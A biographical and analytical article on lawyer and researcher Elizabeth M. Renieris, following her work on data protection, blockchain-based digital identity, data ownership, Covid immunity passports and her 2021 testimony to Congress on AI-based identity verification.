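# Elizabeth M. Renieris: from privacy lawyer to AI ethics researcher at Oxford

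## Legal training and early work in privacy and digital identity, to 2019

Elizabeth M. Renieris is an American-trained lawyer and researcher who works on data protection, digital identity and the governance of artificial intelligence. A 2026 SXSW London speaker profile lists her as a senior research associate at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and as chief executive of HACKYLAWYER, a law and policy consultancy she founded. In *Beyond Data* (MIT Press, 2023), she argues that fifty years of data laws have failed to protect people and that human rights law offers a better basis for governing technology.

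She came to that view after working in the field she criticises. For several years she advised companies on data protection law, and in 2017 and 2018 she worked as a lawyer for two startups that built identity systems on blockchains. At the second, she argued publicly that such systems could comply with European law, a position she later gave up. Most of the evidence about these years comes from Renieris or her employers, in conference biographies, interviews and a LinkedIn page. These sources agree on the posts she held but give few dates.

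### Education and the Facemash episode

Renieris studied government and classics at Harvard from 2002 to 2006, took a law degree at Vanderbilt University between 2007 and 2010, and went to the London School of Economics for a master of laws in 2012–13. These dates, the most complete available, come from LittleSis' *Elizabeth Renieris has/had a position (Counsel, Global Policy) at Evernym*, a database entry that reproduces her LinkedIn page as it stood in 2018. The University of Notre Dame, which hired her in 2021, listed the same degrees without dates. In London she studied intellectual property and cultural property, so privacy was not yet her stated specialty.

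Renieris starts the story earlier, with her fellow student Mark Zuckerberg. In Information Age's *Elizabeth Renieris* (2023), she recalled that he broke into the directories of Harvard's residential houses, copied photographs of female undergraduates and had them compared for attractiveness on a site named Facemash. Harvard Magazine's *How Facebook Escaped Harvard* independently supports the main facts. Zuckerberg took the pictures from the houses' computer systems some months before he launched Facebook in February 2004. About 450 visitors cast 22,000 votes within hours, before the administration shut the site down. Zuckerberg remained a student in good standing.

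The episode's influence on her career is harder to judge, because Renieris has described it differently in two interviews. In the 2023 interview she said that it planted a seed "at the time" and set her on the path to becoming a privacy lawyer. In a 2021 interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*, she said that she did not appreciate its importance at the time, and that the memory came back when she encountered unethical behaviour in the blockchain business. The 2021 account fits her choices better, since she went from law school into government cybersecurity work and then to a course in intellectual property.

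### Homeland Security and private practice

Renieris's first legal job was in the general counsel's office of the Department of Homeland Security, where she worked on cybersecurity policy for a couple of years, between 2010 and 2012 judging by her degree dates. She comes from New York and vividly remembers the attacks of September 11, 2001. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that, while working at the department, she was struck by how much of the emergency apparatus from that period was still running about a decade later. She has drawn on this observation ever since when governments propose a technology as a temporary measure.

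The job also made her a victim of a data breach. In her *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services* (2021), Renieris said she later learned that her personal information was among the records of more than 22 million people that hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees. In 2021 a government-appointed monitoring service was still alerting her that somebody might have used her Social Security number or email address.

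Renieris began working in data protection in London. She says that she arrived in 2012 and "accidentally" began working on the first draft of what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. She has not said for whom she did this work, which could have been anything from helping with the text to advising a client on what it would mean. The work introduced her to online advertising and financial technology, two industries that depend on detailed information about their customers.

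She then practised law on three continents, focusing on financial technology. A biography from her time at Evernym, also reproduced on LittleSis, lists White & Case and Perkins Coie among the firms she worked for but gives no dates or offices. When she returned to the United States, people took her for a blockchain lawyer because, she joked on the podcast, she had read the white paper that introduced Bitcoin. For a while she divided her time between privacy law and the blockchain business, where some of what she saw bothered her.

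### Data protection, privacy and the GDPR

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, keep and share information about identifiable people. Privacy is an older and broader concept. Renieris told the House committee that privacy comes from constitutional and human rights law, protects the individual against unlawful interference with private life, and enables people to exercise other rights, such as freedom of thought. Either can be violated without the other. A shop that keeps a former customer's phone number for ten years for no reason breaks a data protection rule, even if nobody ever looks at the number. Someone who stares through a bedroom window invades privacy without processing any data.

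The GDPR has applied since May 25, 2018. It covers all data that relate to an identifiable person and leaves out data that nobody can trace to one. It also gives out roles: the person is the "data subject", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and a "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. The core principles come down to a short list of duties. An organisation must

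- treat data lawfully, fairly and openly;
- collect them for a stated purpose and not turn them to an incompatible one;
- take no more than the purpose requires, which lawyers call data minimisation;
- keep them accurate;
- delete them, or strip out whatever identifies people, once the purpose has lapsed (storage limitation);
- keep them secure;
- be able to show that it has done all this (accountability).

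People also have rights under the law, including the right to see their data, correct it and, in many circumstances, have it erased.

Facemash is a fair test of these rules, although no such law applied to it. It took photographs from house directories and used them in a beauty contest, which would have broken the rule on purposes, and the houses had plainly not kept the photographs secure. But Elissa Poorman, a student at the time, told Harvard Magazine that what upset her was the sexism, and that she wondered whether she was on the site and what her rating was. The principles cover the misuse of the pictures fairly well but hardly address the humiliation. Renieris later made a similar criticism of data protection law.

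In early 2018 she was still working within that law but was already unsure how well it would last. Her LinkedIn article "GDPR Compliance in the Age of Robots" discussed three of its provisions. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes decisions about them. Article 12 requires the organisation to give this information in clear and plain language, and Article 22 gives people a right to have a human intervene. Renieris asked how a company could meet these requirements with a neural network whose results its builders could not explain. She also asked, without answering, whether the solution might be a new model of data ownership, perhaps using blockchain, in which the terms "controller" and "data subject" would lose their meaning.

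### Civic, Evernym and self-sovereign identity

By then Renieris had already worked for one blockchain identity company. She was general counsel of Civic Technologies, in the San Francisco Bay Area, from July to October 2017, according to her LinkedIn profile. A speaker biography for the 2017 MIT Legal Forum also lists the post. Civic was a new company that, according to Bitcoin Magazine, aimed to verify identities cheaply and securely through a blockchain, using digital signatures to show that nobody had tampered with a person's details. Renieris then became principal of Ouroboros LLP, a Washington practice in blockchain and privacy law.

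In 2018 she joined Evernym as global policy counsel. LinkedIn gives only the year, but the conference programme *Privacy & Security in Blockchain ID* (KuppingerCole, 2018) lists her as speaking for Evernym on May 16, 2018. She had probably left by mid-2019, though none of these sources gives the month. *Elizabeth Renieris*, a MyData conference biography from about that time, describes her as the founder of HACKYLAWYER and mentions in-house work at two digital identity startups only as part of her experience.

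Evernym worked on self-sovereign identity, one way of organising digital identity. A digital identity is a set of electronic records, such as a name, birth date or licence number, used to establish who a person is in a transaction. Usually a company or government office keeps the records and vouches for them each time. In a self-sovereign system, people carry their own credentials in a digital wallet, typically on a phone, and show them to whoever needs to see them.

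The standard example is proof of age, which involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. Suppose a 30-year-old woman wants to buy a drink in an American bar, where the legal age is 21. The issuer is the state agency that grants driving licences. It checks her birth date, writes it into a digital credential and signs the credential with a secret cryptographic key. The woman, as the holder, stores the credential in her digital wallet. The bar is the verifier. Its device requests proof that she is over 21, and her wallet sends only that fact and evidence of the agency's signature. Either the agency has signed "over 21" as a separate statement, or the wallet produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the signed birth date is early enough without disclosing it. A plastic licence would have shown the bartender her full birth date, and usually her name and address.

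To confirm that the signature is the agency's, the bar needs the agency's public key, the published counterpart of the secret one, from a source it can trust. That source is the blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy, with entries linked by cryptography so that nobody can quietly change an old one. OpenForum Europe (2018) explained that a blockchain lets people look up identifiers without a central directory, but added that it does not solve the identity problem by itself. The bar's device finds the agency's identifier, obtains the key and checks the signature without contacting the agency, so the agency does not learn where she drinks.

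The term "self-sovereign" suggests more control than the individual gets, because the agency still decides who gets a credential and what goes into it. *Self-sovereign identity*, a scholarly article that quotes a 2020 definition by Renieris, notes that issuers keep this privilege, while the individual gains the ability to present claims without an intermediary. A valid signature proves that the agency issued the credential to someone over 21, but a 19-year-old may be holding her sister's phone. Renieris told Congress that verifying that the holder is the person the credential describes was among the biggest unsolved problems of this approach.

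Her work at Evernym dealt with the law around such exchanges, including data protection and "trust frameworks", the agreed rules on who may issue credentials, who may rely on them and who pays when one turns out to be false. The right to erasure posed a difficulty because a blockchain is meant to be permanent. In a webinar for Evernym, *Liability under GDPR and the Self-Sovereign Identity Model*, Renieris called it a myth that the two were inherently at odds. She said it depended on what was written to the ledger. The systems she had in mind kept credentials off it, so the birth date in the example above would stay in the wallet and there would be no such data on the ledger to erase. She also mentioned forking, where the participants continue from a changed copy of the record.

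Many specialists accepted the first half of that argument. The EU Blockchain Observatory and Forum's *Opposites attract* (2018), a summary of a workshop held that June, recorded general agreement that nobody should store personal data directly on a blockchain. It also showed where the argument was weak. Participants increasingly accepted that encrypted or scrambled data still count as personal if they relate back to a person, but were unsure what this meant for public keys, which a ledger may well contain. They also could not say who the controller is when every computer in a public network holds a copy. Forking gives up some of the permanence that people wanted from a blockchain. By September 2019 Renieris had reversed her position in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, lists as "Forget erasure: why blockchain is really incompatible with the GDPR".

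### HACKYLAWYER and Women in Identity

Renieris dates the idea for her consultancy, HACKYLAWYER, to late 2017, shortly after she left Civic. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she had watched technologists talk past lawyers and policymakers, and thought that someone with legal training and a fair grasp of the technology could translate between them. Her biographies call this "law and policy engineering". The business may have started later than the idea, because her 2018 LinkedIn page lists Ouroboros and Evernym as her main posts for those years and does not include HACKYLAWYER among her recent work.

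Its best-known clients are the World Bank, the UK Parliament and the European Commission. Renieris has described the subject of the advice only in general terms, as the intersection of data protection, blockchain, AI and digital identity. The MyData biography identifies the recipients more exactly for two of the three. In Britain, the recipient was the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Blockchain. Such groups are informal gatherings of members of both houses. They have no official status within Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Identity APPG*, a page about a sister group, so "advised the UK Parliament" is a generous description.

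In Europe, she advised the EU Blockchain Observatory, which *EU Blockchain Observatory and Forum Workshop on GDPR, data policy and compliance* (2018) describes as an initiative led by the European Commission's digital policy department. The Observatory held workshops on both of her subjects that year, the GDPR in June and electronic identity in November. The summary of the November workshop, *Being ourselves, everywhere* (2018), uses the same proof-of-age example, with 18 as the threshold. Neither workshop summary names her, so her contribution remains unclear. Her biographies give neither a date nor a project for her work with the World Bank.

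By mid-2019 Renieris was also policy counsel to Women in Identity, an organisation that works to expand opportunities for women in the identity industry. According to its *What we do*, the group wants diverse teams to build identity systems so that everyone can use them. Renieris had seen a lack of diversity at first hand in the technical groups that write identity standards, and she later described those groups to Congress as overwhelmingly white, western and male. In autumn 2019 she was due to begin a year as a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, where she planned to design new legal frameworks for the digital age.

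## Fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, 2019 to 2021

Renieris held three overlapping research fellowships in these years. In June 2019 the Berkman Klein Center (2019) named her one of 19 new fellows for the academic year starting that autumn. She remained part of the centre's community in 2020–21, and by January 2021 her title was affiliate.

Her next fellowship was in technology and human rights at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. She was not among the programme's first 15 fellows, whom the school announced in 2019, but she had joined by January 2021. Her stated starting point was now human rights law. A KuppingerCole speaker biography describes her project there as "a recalibrated human rights framework for data governance", whereas her MyData biography for the Berkman Klein year had mentioned only "new and improved legal frameworks for the digital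 age".

The third fellowship was at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, which announced her as one of 14 practitioner fellows on January 14, 2021 (Stanford PACS, *DCSL Names Practitioner Fellows 2021-22*). Her project was titled "Deconstructing Digital Identity for Civil Society" (Stanford CCSRE, *Elizabeth M. Renieris*). She wanted to study how digital identity systems affect civil and human rights, and to prevent the "enclosure" of the digital public sphere by private identity systems. The term, which comes from the fencing of common land, here means that companies would control the credentials people need to take part in public life online. Asked how she planned to change the world, she answered, "By challenging the assumptions that gave rise to the likes of Mark Zuckerberg."

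She published her main essays criticizing her old industry's ideas during the Berkman Klein year, between September 2019 and May 2020. For most of that time, she was still advising the field as a member of the technical advisory committee of ID2020, an alliance that promotes digital identity for people who have none.

### Blockchain and the GDPR

In *Forget erasure*, Renieris (2019) returned to the legal question she had worked on at Evernym, the self-sovereign identity company. Much of the debate about blockchain and the GDPR concerned the right to erasure. Renieris instead tested blockchain against all seven of the GDPR's core principles and concluded that it was incompatible with the law.

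This charge is more serious because the principles apply as soon as a company collects the data, whether or not anyone complains. The right to erasure has exceptions, and a company might hope that few people will ever use it.

Suppose a college writes a student's name and exam mark to a public blockchain:

- Thousands of computers now hold copies where one record would have done, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation.
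- Anyone can read the mark and use it for anything, so the college cannot confine it to the original purpose.
- If the mark is wrong, the college can add a correction, but the error stays on the record.
- The entry outlasts its purpose, which is a storage limitation problem even if the student never asks for deletion.
- A regulator who wants someone to answer for all this will find that the college controls only its own copy.

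On security the result is mixed. Tampering is difficult, but a public ledger keeps nothing confidential.

The accountability problem was already familiar to lawyers. Oxford Law Blogs' *Blockchains and the GDPR* (2018) made a strong case that the people running a blockchain network's computers will usually count as controllers, though they have too little influence over the ledger to carry out a controller's duties. The post concluded that most blockchain projects of the time were probably incompatible with the GDPR.

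Defenders of self-sovereign identity can answer, as Renieris used to, that personal data should be kept off the ledger. This is a good answer when the ledger holds only a government agency's public key, because an agency has no data protection rights and so none of the college's problems arise. It is weaker for systems that also put individuals' keys or identifiers on the ledger.

Legal scholars have disagreed with her too. Mendis and Etherton, in *Broken Link*, came close to the opposite view, finding blockchain generally consistent with the GDPR's requirements except for making data "forgotten". Pagallo, Bassi and colleagues, in *Chronicle of a Clash Foretold*, held that compliant blockchain systems are feasible, although they expected regulators and courts to test the technical solutions. Esu (2025), in *Blockchain and data protection*, also seeks a solution, but to the problem of storage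 limitation, which supports Renieris's claim that the difficulty extends beyond individual requests for deletion.

In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, announced draft guidelines to help organisations that use blockchains comply with the law (EDPB 2025). It adopted the final version on July 7, 2026, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* found very few changes from the draft. According to the law firm, the board does not accept the technology's difficulties as an excuse for breaking the law. PPC Land summarised the practical effect in its headline, *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

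The guidelines support Renieris on the scope of the problem, since a blockchain project has to comply with the whole regulation, but they do not support the word "incompatible". In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) dismissed the complaint that it was banning public blockchains, calling it a general opinion unrelated to the substance of the guidelines. It still recommended permissioned blockchains, in which only approved participants may run the network, because these make it easier to establish who is responsible for what. A careful designer can still use a blockchain lawfully, most easily by giving up the openness that attracted many people to the technology. Renieris's 2018 advice to look at what goes on the ledger has held up better than her later title suggests.

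### Contextual identity

In December 2019 Renieris moved from the law to the idea of digital identity itself with *It's Time for Contextual Identity*, which drew on the work of Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology. Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates those norms. For example, if a patient tells her doctor that she is depressed, the doctor can tell a specialist without breaching her privacy, but not her employer. To judge a flow of information, one has to know who is sending what to whom, about whom and on what terms.

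Renieris used this idea to argue that the "privacy disaster" of online life came from treating everything digital as "a single monolithic context". A person's bank, clinic and dating site belong to different settings with different norms, but all ask for consent in much the same way. She then argued that digital identity systems were repeating the mistake, and that any system built on it was "doomed to fail".

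A few days later, she took the argument further in the trade publication CoinDesk. Some technologists wanted to add an "identity layer" to the web, a standard way for any site to identify its visitors. Renieris (2019) objected in *An Identity Layer for the Web Would Identify Us Everywhere* that so much of life now runs through digital systems that this layer "would become an identity layer for our lives". A tool that treats the digital world as one context would then put nearly everything people do into that context.

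The premise had appeared earlier in *Faceted Id/entity*, Boyd's thesis at the MIT Media Lab, which argued that people use context to show only one facet of themselves and that digital environments had altered their sense of context. It also appears in the identity field, where Identity Woman's *What is Identity?*, a guide for people interested in digital identity, praises the freedom to move between communities and develop a different side of oneself in each.

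Supporters of self-sovereign identity can also argue that they have built what she asked for. Besides limiting what each check discloses, a wallet can use a different identifier with each organisation, so that a bar and a clinic cannot link their records of the same person. This improves on a single login that follows a person from site to site, and it addresses much of what Nissenbaum's theory would count as an improper flow of information.

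The wallet's cryptography can limit what each check discloses, but it does not settle how often people should have to identify themselves. A bar already checks ages, so the wallet replaces a more intrusive check. A news site that has never asked who its readers are might start asking once checking is easy, and readers would lose some anonymity however little each check disclosed. Limits on when an organisation may ask have to come from law or custom.

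### Selling and owning data

In early 2018 Renieris wondered whether a new model of data ownership might solve some of the GDPR's problems with AI, but by the spring of 2020 she had decided it would make matters worse.

The idea was popular at the time. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, had proposed treating "Data as a Property Right". Economists also had a case for it. Malwarebytes' *‘Data as property’ promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019) quotes Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, who pointed out that data, unlike a plate of sushi, are still there after someone consumes them. If consumers could sell their data, they could share the same information with several organisations, which would benefit both them and society.

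Renieris, Naik and Penn (2020), in *You Really Don’t Want to Sell Your Data*, published in Slate that April, answered that without fundamental legal rights behind it, "data ownership will erode the control of those who need it most". Someone who sells a car has no say in where the buyer drives it, but someone who gives data to a company under the GDPR keeps her rights over the data. If ownership replaced those rights, she would give up lasting control for a single payment. People short of money would be under the most pressure to sell, and they are often the people a lender or a welfare office can hurt most by using their data.

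In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove adds two practical objections. People cannot value their data accurately, so they will tend to sell it too cheaply. And a company that has clearly "purchased" data may feel entitled to use it more widely than under today's vague arrangements. The reuse Tonetti describes also disadvantages the seller, because a buyer can use and copy the data indefinitely.

The argument against ownership without rights does not refute Yang's better proposal, which combined ownership with seven rights (Chen, 2019). These included the right to know what a company collects and how it will use it, the right to download the data in a standard format, and the right to be told when ownership changes hands. In June 2020, Yang also proposed a remedy for weak bargaining power (Yang, 2020). Californians could use their state's new privacy law to form a union that would set a price for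 their data, negotiate with technology companies and pay its members a dividend.

Renieris agreed that individuals were too weak on their own. The Berkman Klein Center lists another of her essays from that April, "The future of data governance", which called for a move beyond individualistic approaches. But a union gets its members a better price for giving up control, and giving people a right to be told that their data have a new owner does not let them prevent the transfer. Renieris and her co-authors have the stronger argument on this point.

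In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, Bambauer raises a more awkward challenge, arguing that privacy laws already treat data much like property because a company must get a person's consent before putting their data to a new use. Bambauer says the main differences from property make it harder for people to sell or give away control. If so, Renieris was defending a kind of property that its owner cannot fully sell, and her position is closer to Yang's than the Slate headline implied. The New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product But Do You Own the Data* (2025) still described data ownership as a grey area in American law.

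### Immunity passports and the pandemic

The coronavirus pandemic gave Renieris a case in which to apply human rights law directly. In March 2020, as governments considered tracking people's movements and contacts, Renieris (2020), in *When privacy meets pandemic*, proposed three established tests for any measure that interferes with privacy:

1. **Legality:** does the measure have a clear basis in law?
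2. **Necessity:** is it needed to achieve a legitimate aim, or would something less intrusive do?
3. **Proportionality:** is the benefit great enough to justify the harm to people's rights?

She insisted on taking them "in that order". Starting with proportionality concedes that the measure is needed, and she wanted concrete evidence of that first. She was particularly wary of claims of need from companies that stood to profit or governments afraid of appearing to have lost control.

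Immunity passports were an obvious candidate for these tests. These were proposed paper or digital certificates showing that the holder had antibodies to the virus, so that they could return to work or travel. Several companies wanted to issue them as credentials verified through a blockchain, much like the proof of age described earlier. In *The Dangers of Blockchain-Enabled “Immunity Passports” for COVID-19*, Renieris, Bucher and Smith (2020) opposed the idea on legal, medical and technical grounds. Sherri Bucher was a global health researcher at Indiana University, and Christian Smith ran a company developing privacy technology.

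They argued on legal grounds that the passports could interfere with privacy, with freedom of movement, assembly and association, and with the rights to work and education, even if nobody had to carry one. An optional pass becomes compulsory in practice if an employer turns away everyone who lacks it. Renieris made a similar point about welfare payments that June, when she wrote that "there is no meaningful choice between compulsory digitization or exclusion".

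The medical evidence was also missing. In late April the World Health Organization had warned that there was "no evidence" that people who had recovered were protected from a second infection. A passport could prove that its holder had tested positive for antibodies, but no one knew whether that made the holder safe to work beside. On the evidence available that spring, the scheme failed the test of necessity, so there was no need to consider proportionality.

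The technical criticism was aimed at Renieris's former field. According to CoinDesk's *Resignation at identity initiative raises doubts about immunity passes*, she and her co-authors regarded the standards for such credentials as premature and experimental. The main standard described how to format the data but not a complete system for exchanging them. There was also no proven way for ordinary people to look after their cryptographic keys, especially offline. Someone who lost the key to an immunity passport might be unable to go to work, which is more serious than losing the points on a loyalty card.

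Around the same time, Renieris resigned from ID2020's committee. The alliance, whose partners included Microsoft and Accenture, had published a paper in April on designing health certificates that protect privacy. She said an early draft presented Microsoft's blockchain work and a blockchain-based credentials project as possible solutions, and that when she questioned the passage, ID2020 removed it instead of discussing the technology's risks. She told CoinDesk, "This is 100% a hammer looking for a nail", and in her resignation email she complained of secrecy, corporate influence and "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating a social problem as a technical one.

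Dakota Gruener, ID2020's executive director, replied that technology was no panacea and that certificates without legal and technical safeguards would do more harm than good. Ledger Insights, a trade publication, built on this to object that Renieris had not considered the alternative. Some Covid projects ignored the standards she criticised, it argued, and if governments were going to issue certificates anyway, they could issue ones built on much worse standards. This is a sound argument for having good standards ready, but as an argument for immunity passports it depends on the assumption that they were inevitable, which she wanted people to question.

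Her critics could have made a stronger argument from human rights law. Lockdowns also restricted movement, work and education, and did so for everyone. According to a report on Covid passes for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, failing to lift restrictions can interfere with protected rights. If a certificate could reliably identify people who posed little risk, governments would need to justify keeping them at home. This argument was weak in May 2020, when no certificate could do that, but grew stronger as vaccines arrived and the evidence on immunity improved. The European Union introduced Covid certificates in July 2021 and verified them with conventional digital signatures, without a blockchain.

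## The Notre Dame–IBM lab, Congress and CIGI, from 2021

In January 2021, while she still held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, Renieris became founding director of the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab and a professor of the practice at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. That July she testified to Congress on digital identity, speaking for herself rather than the Lab. She also began writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

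### The Lab

Notre Dame and IBM launched the Lab on June 30, 2020, with $20 million that IBM had committed over ten years. Gibbons (2020) writes in *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab to tackle the ethical implications* that its task was to conduct applied research and promote models for the ethical use of technology in business and government. It became the applied arm of the university's Technology Ethics Center, which dates from 2019. Early plans covered bias in facial recognition and who should have access to quantum computers powerful enough to break encryption, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *IBM, Notre Dame Launch Lab to Focus on Tech Ethics*.

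On her appointment, Renieris said the Lab would focus on "applied, relational ethics" and steer technology towards "more equity and justice". She did not define "relational" in the announcement, but in philosophy it usually describes an ethics that starts from people's dependence on one another and the power some hold over others. That fits her call the year before for a less individualistic approach to data. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, gave a different priority in the University of Notre Dame announcement, which was to develop industry standards that "build trust in responsible technology".

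As director, Renieris hosted a podcast, *Tech on Earth*, to explore what religious and secular ethical traditions could contribute to technology ethics. In one episode, the philosopher Shannon Vallor described "moral debt", the burden that builds up when a society puts off a moral problem it can tolerate for now (the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*). Her example was MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. By her account, more than 75 percent of its accusations were false, and the state let it run for several years because automation saved money. The Lab also co-hosted a talk on digital identity and power in September 2021, with two speakers from Kenya (ThinkND's *TEC Talks* (2021)), and it supports white papers by faculty and student researchers.

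Renieris had left by November 2023, when Notre Dame named the computer scientist Nuno Moniz managing director. Garry's *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership* does not mention her, so Moniz may not have been her immediate successor. Neither the date of her departure nor the reason is public.

A company that funds ethics research can influence which questions researchers ask without changing their findings. The Lab's stated safeguard is a steering committee on which Notre Dame and IBM have equal representation, so neither can outvote the other. IBM's three members include its controller and a co-chair of its AI ethics board.

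The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* describes 11 projects that paired Notre Dame faculty with IBM researchers, including one that built a tool for measuring the business value of ethical AI. One theme of the Lab's 2025 conference, held at an IBM office, was that "ethics must earn their keep". A researcher who thinks a profitable product should not exist might struggle to find a place in such a programme. But the Lab also helped fund a programme that trained nearly 3,000 journalists to report critically on AI, and nothing stops them from investigating IBM. Renieris criticised commercial identity systems while she was director, so the funding evidently did not silence her on that subject.

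In 2026 the Lab has two directors, Megan McDermott for Notre Dame and Sara Berger for IBM, and focuses on how AI agents are changing work.

### Testimony to Congress

On July 16, 2021, Renieris submitted ten pages of written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The hearing was about verifying people's identity while preserving their privacy. She began by arguing that digital identity was becoming critical infrastructure, the American term for systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. Her example was the recent attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. The attackers got into an old network with a single stolen password because it did not require a second proof of identity.

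She also warned that private companies were taking over this infrastructure. Apple and Google together had more than 99 percent of the market for smartphone operating systems, and both had recently introduced digital identity wallets. She therefore wanted the federal government to lead in setting standards.

This brought her closer to one of her critics, the trade publication Ledger Insights. It had argued in 2020 that if governments were going to issue Covid certificates anyway, good standards were better than bad ones. Renieris now made a similar case for digital identity in general, but added that the law should also limit when anyone may demand identification, which Ledger Insights had not emphasised.

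### How AI checks a face

Much of the testimony concerned remote identity verification, the check a bank might run when someone opens an account by phone. Renieris distinguished it from authentication, which happens each time the customer comes back. The check has four steps:

1. The customer photographs her passport or driving licence and takes a live picture or video of her face.
2. A machine-learning model extracts the details from the document and looks for signs of tampering, such as an altered birth date.
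3. If the document seems genuine, the model compares the photograph on it with the live image and estimates how similar the faces are.
4. If they are similar enough, the customer passes.

Somebody has to set the threshold for what counts as "similar enough". A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people. If a benefits office checked a million genuine claimants and wrongly rejected 1 percent, 10,000 people would have to prove who they were in some other way. Renieris warned that people often had no alternative, because services were dropping their physical options. She added that many biometric systems showed racial and gender bias, which would make errors more common for some groups than for others.

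Her more original point was about people who never use the system. A model that compares faces needs millions of images to learn from, and public debate tends to overlook the people in them. Suppose a vendor trains its model on a woman's photograph and sells the product to a bank, which puts its own name on it. A customer the system rejects can at least complain to the bank. The woman in the photograph has no dealings with the bank or the vendor and probably does not know that either has benefited from her face. Renieris argued that responsibility breaks down along this chain, leaving people with little control over their images and little recourse.

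The GDPR addresses part of this objection by giving people rights against any organisation that controls their data, including one they have never dealt with. But a right of erasure does little for someone who does not know whom to ask, and deleting a photograph does not by itself remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Who gets paid for a check

When a customer shows a plastic driving licence in a bar, nobody earns anything and the agency that issued it does not find out. Renieris told the task force that digital identity would change both. Companies that sell AI face checks often charge for each one. Designers of self-sovereign identity had proposed a similar fee, which the verifier would pay to the issuer each time it relied on a credential. The bar, for example, would pay the licensing agency.

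Renieris argued that such fees could encourage overuse, but a bar that pays for every check has a reason to make fewer. The danger comes from those who receive the money. A vendor will want more businesses to ask for identification, and a government agency that earns a fee could also have a say in the rules that require checks. Flat subscriptions, which she mentioned as an alternative, remove the bar's reason to limit checks, because each additional one costs it nothing.

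Her point about billing is harder to answer. The wallet's cryptography keeps the agency from learning where the customer drinks. But if the bar owes the agency money for each check, someone has to count the checks. Unless the designers separate payments from personal data, the agency could learn from the invoices where the customer drinks.

### Secrecy and privacy

Engineers who build identity systems, Renieris said, treat privacy as "a kind of mathematical exercise in secrecy and/or anonymity". By that measure the proof-of-age wallet does very well. She objected that a system can keep its data secret and still harm people. If a credential's format allows only "male" or "female", some people cannot describe themselves accurately, however good the encryption. Data that never leave a phone can also be used to manipulate its owner.

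In March 2021 Renieris wrote for CIGI about Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of proposals for advertising without the cookies that track people between websites. Under one proposal, the browser would sort people into groups with similar browsing habits and tell advertisers only the group. Advertisers would learn less about each person but could still target them.

Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, are technical methods that limit what data a system reveals. In an April 2021 essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Renieris accepted that they reduce some of the risks of "legitimate uses of data", but warned that relying on them too much "risks making privacy the handmaiden of surveillance", in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center. In Congress, she added that many PETs were unproven at scale, and so complex that they could defeat their own purpose. Her greater worry was that a system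 that looks private makes organisations more comfortable asking for identification where they never used to.

The Royal Society's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* is more optimistic that these methods can make sensitive data available quickly and safely for public benefit. The two views are compatible when the purpose is sound. If several hospitals want to study a disease, a PET that lets them analyse their records without pooling them is a clear improvement. People disagree about whether targeted advertising or routine identity checks should happen at all, and a PET cannot settle that disagreement.

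Later research has moved closer to her view. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) accepts that PETs often protect privacy without making a system less useful, but uses Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to examine where they go wrong. Murphy and Shrishak conclude in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) that PETs often fall short when their designers treat privacy as only confidentiality. Their two cases are the Privacy Sandbox and NeuralHash, Apple's 2021 proposal to detect images of child sexual abuse by checking photographs on people's phones.

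### Six recommendations and a stalled bill

Renieris ended her testimony with six recommendations. Congress should

1. recognise digital identity as critical infrastructure;
2. have the federal government lead on standards, with the Improving Digital Identity Act as "a good first step";
3. make those standards deal specifically with AI and blockchain;
4. set limits on the use of identity systems, including when and why anyone may require identification;
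5. ensure a public option, like the electronic identity planned in Europe, that does not depend on profit;
6. prevent digital identity from becoming another means of surveillance and control.

The last two are in tension, because a government that provides digital identity is well placed to watch how people use it. Renieris tried to reduce this risk by ruling out a mandatory, biometric national identity scheme and any single number that would link a person's records across work, health and banking. These limits are sensible, but a later government could remove them. The fourth recommendation would do the most to protect people, since it applies to both public and private systems. She compared it to existing laws that restrict when shops may scan a customer's driving licence.

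The Improving Digital Identity Act was more modest. Representative Bill Foster, who chaired the task force, had introduced it on June 30, 2021, with 11 Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It would have created a task force on secure ways for government agencies to confirm people's details. It also called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write a framework of standards, according to Biometric Update's *US Congressmen reintroduce sweeping digital ID bill*. A House committee approved an amended version 22 to 15 on July 20, 2022, the last action that ProPublica's *Improving Digital Identity Act of 2021* (2021) records.

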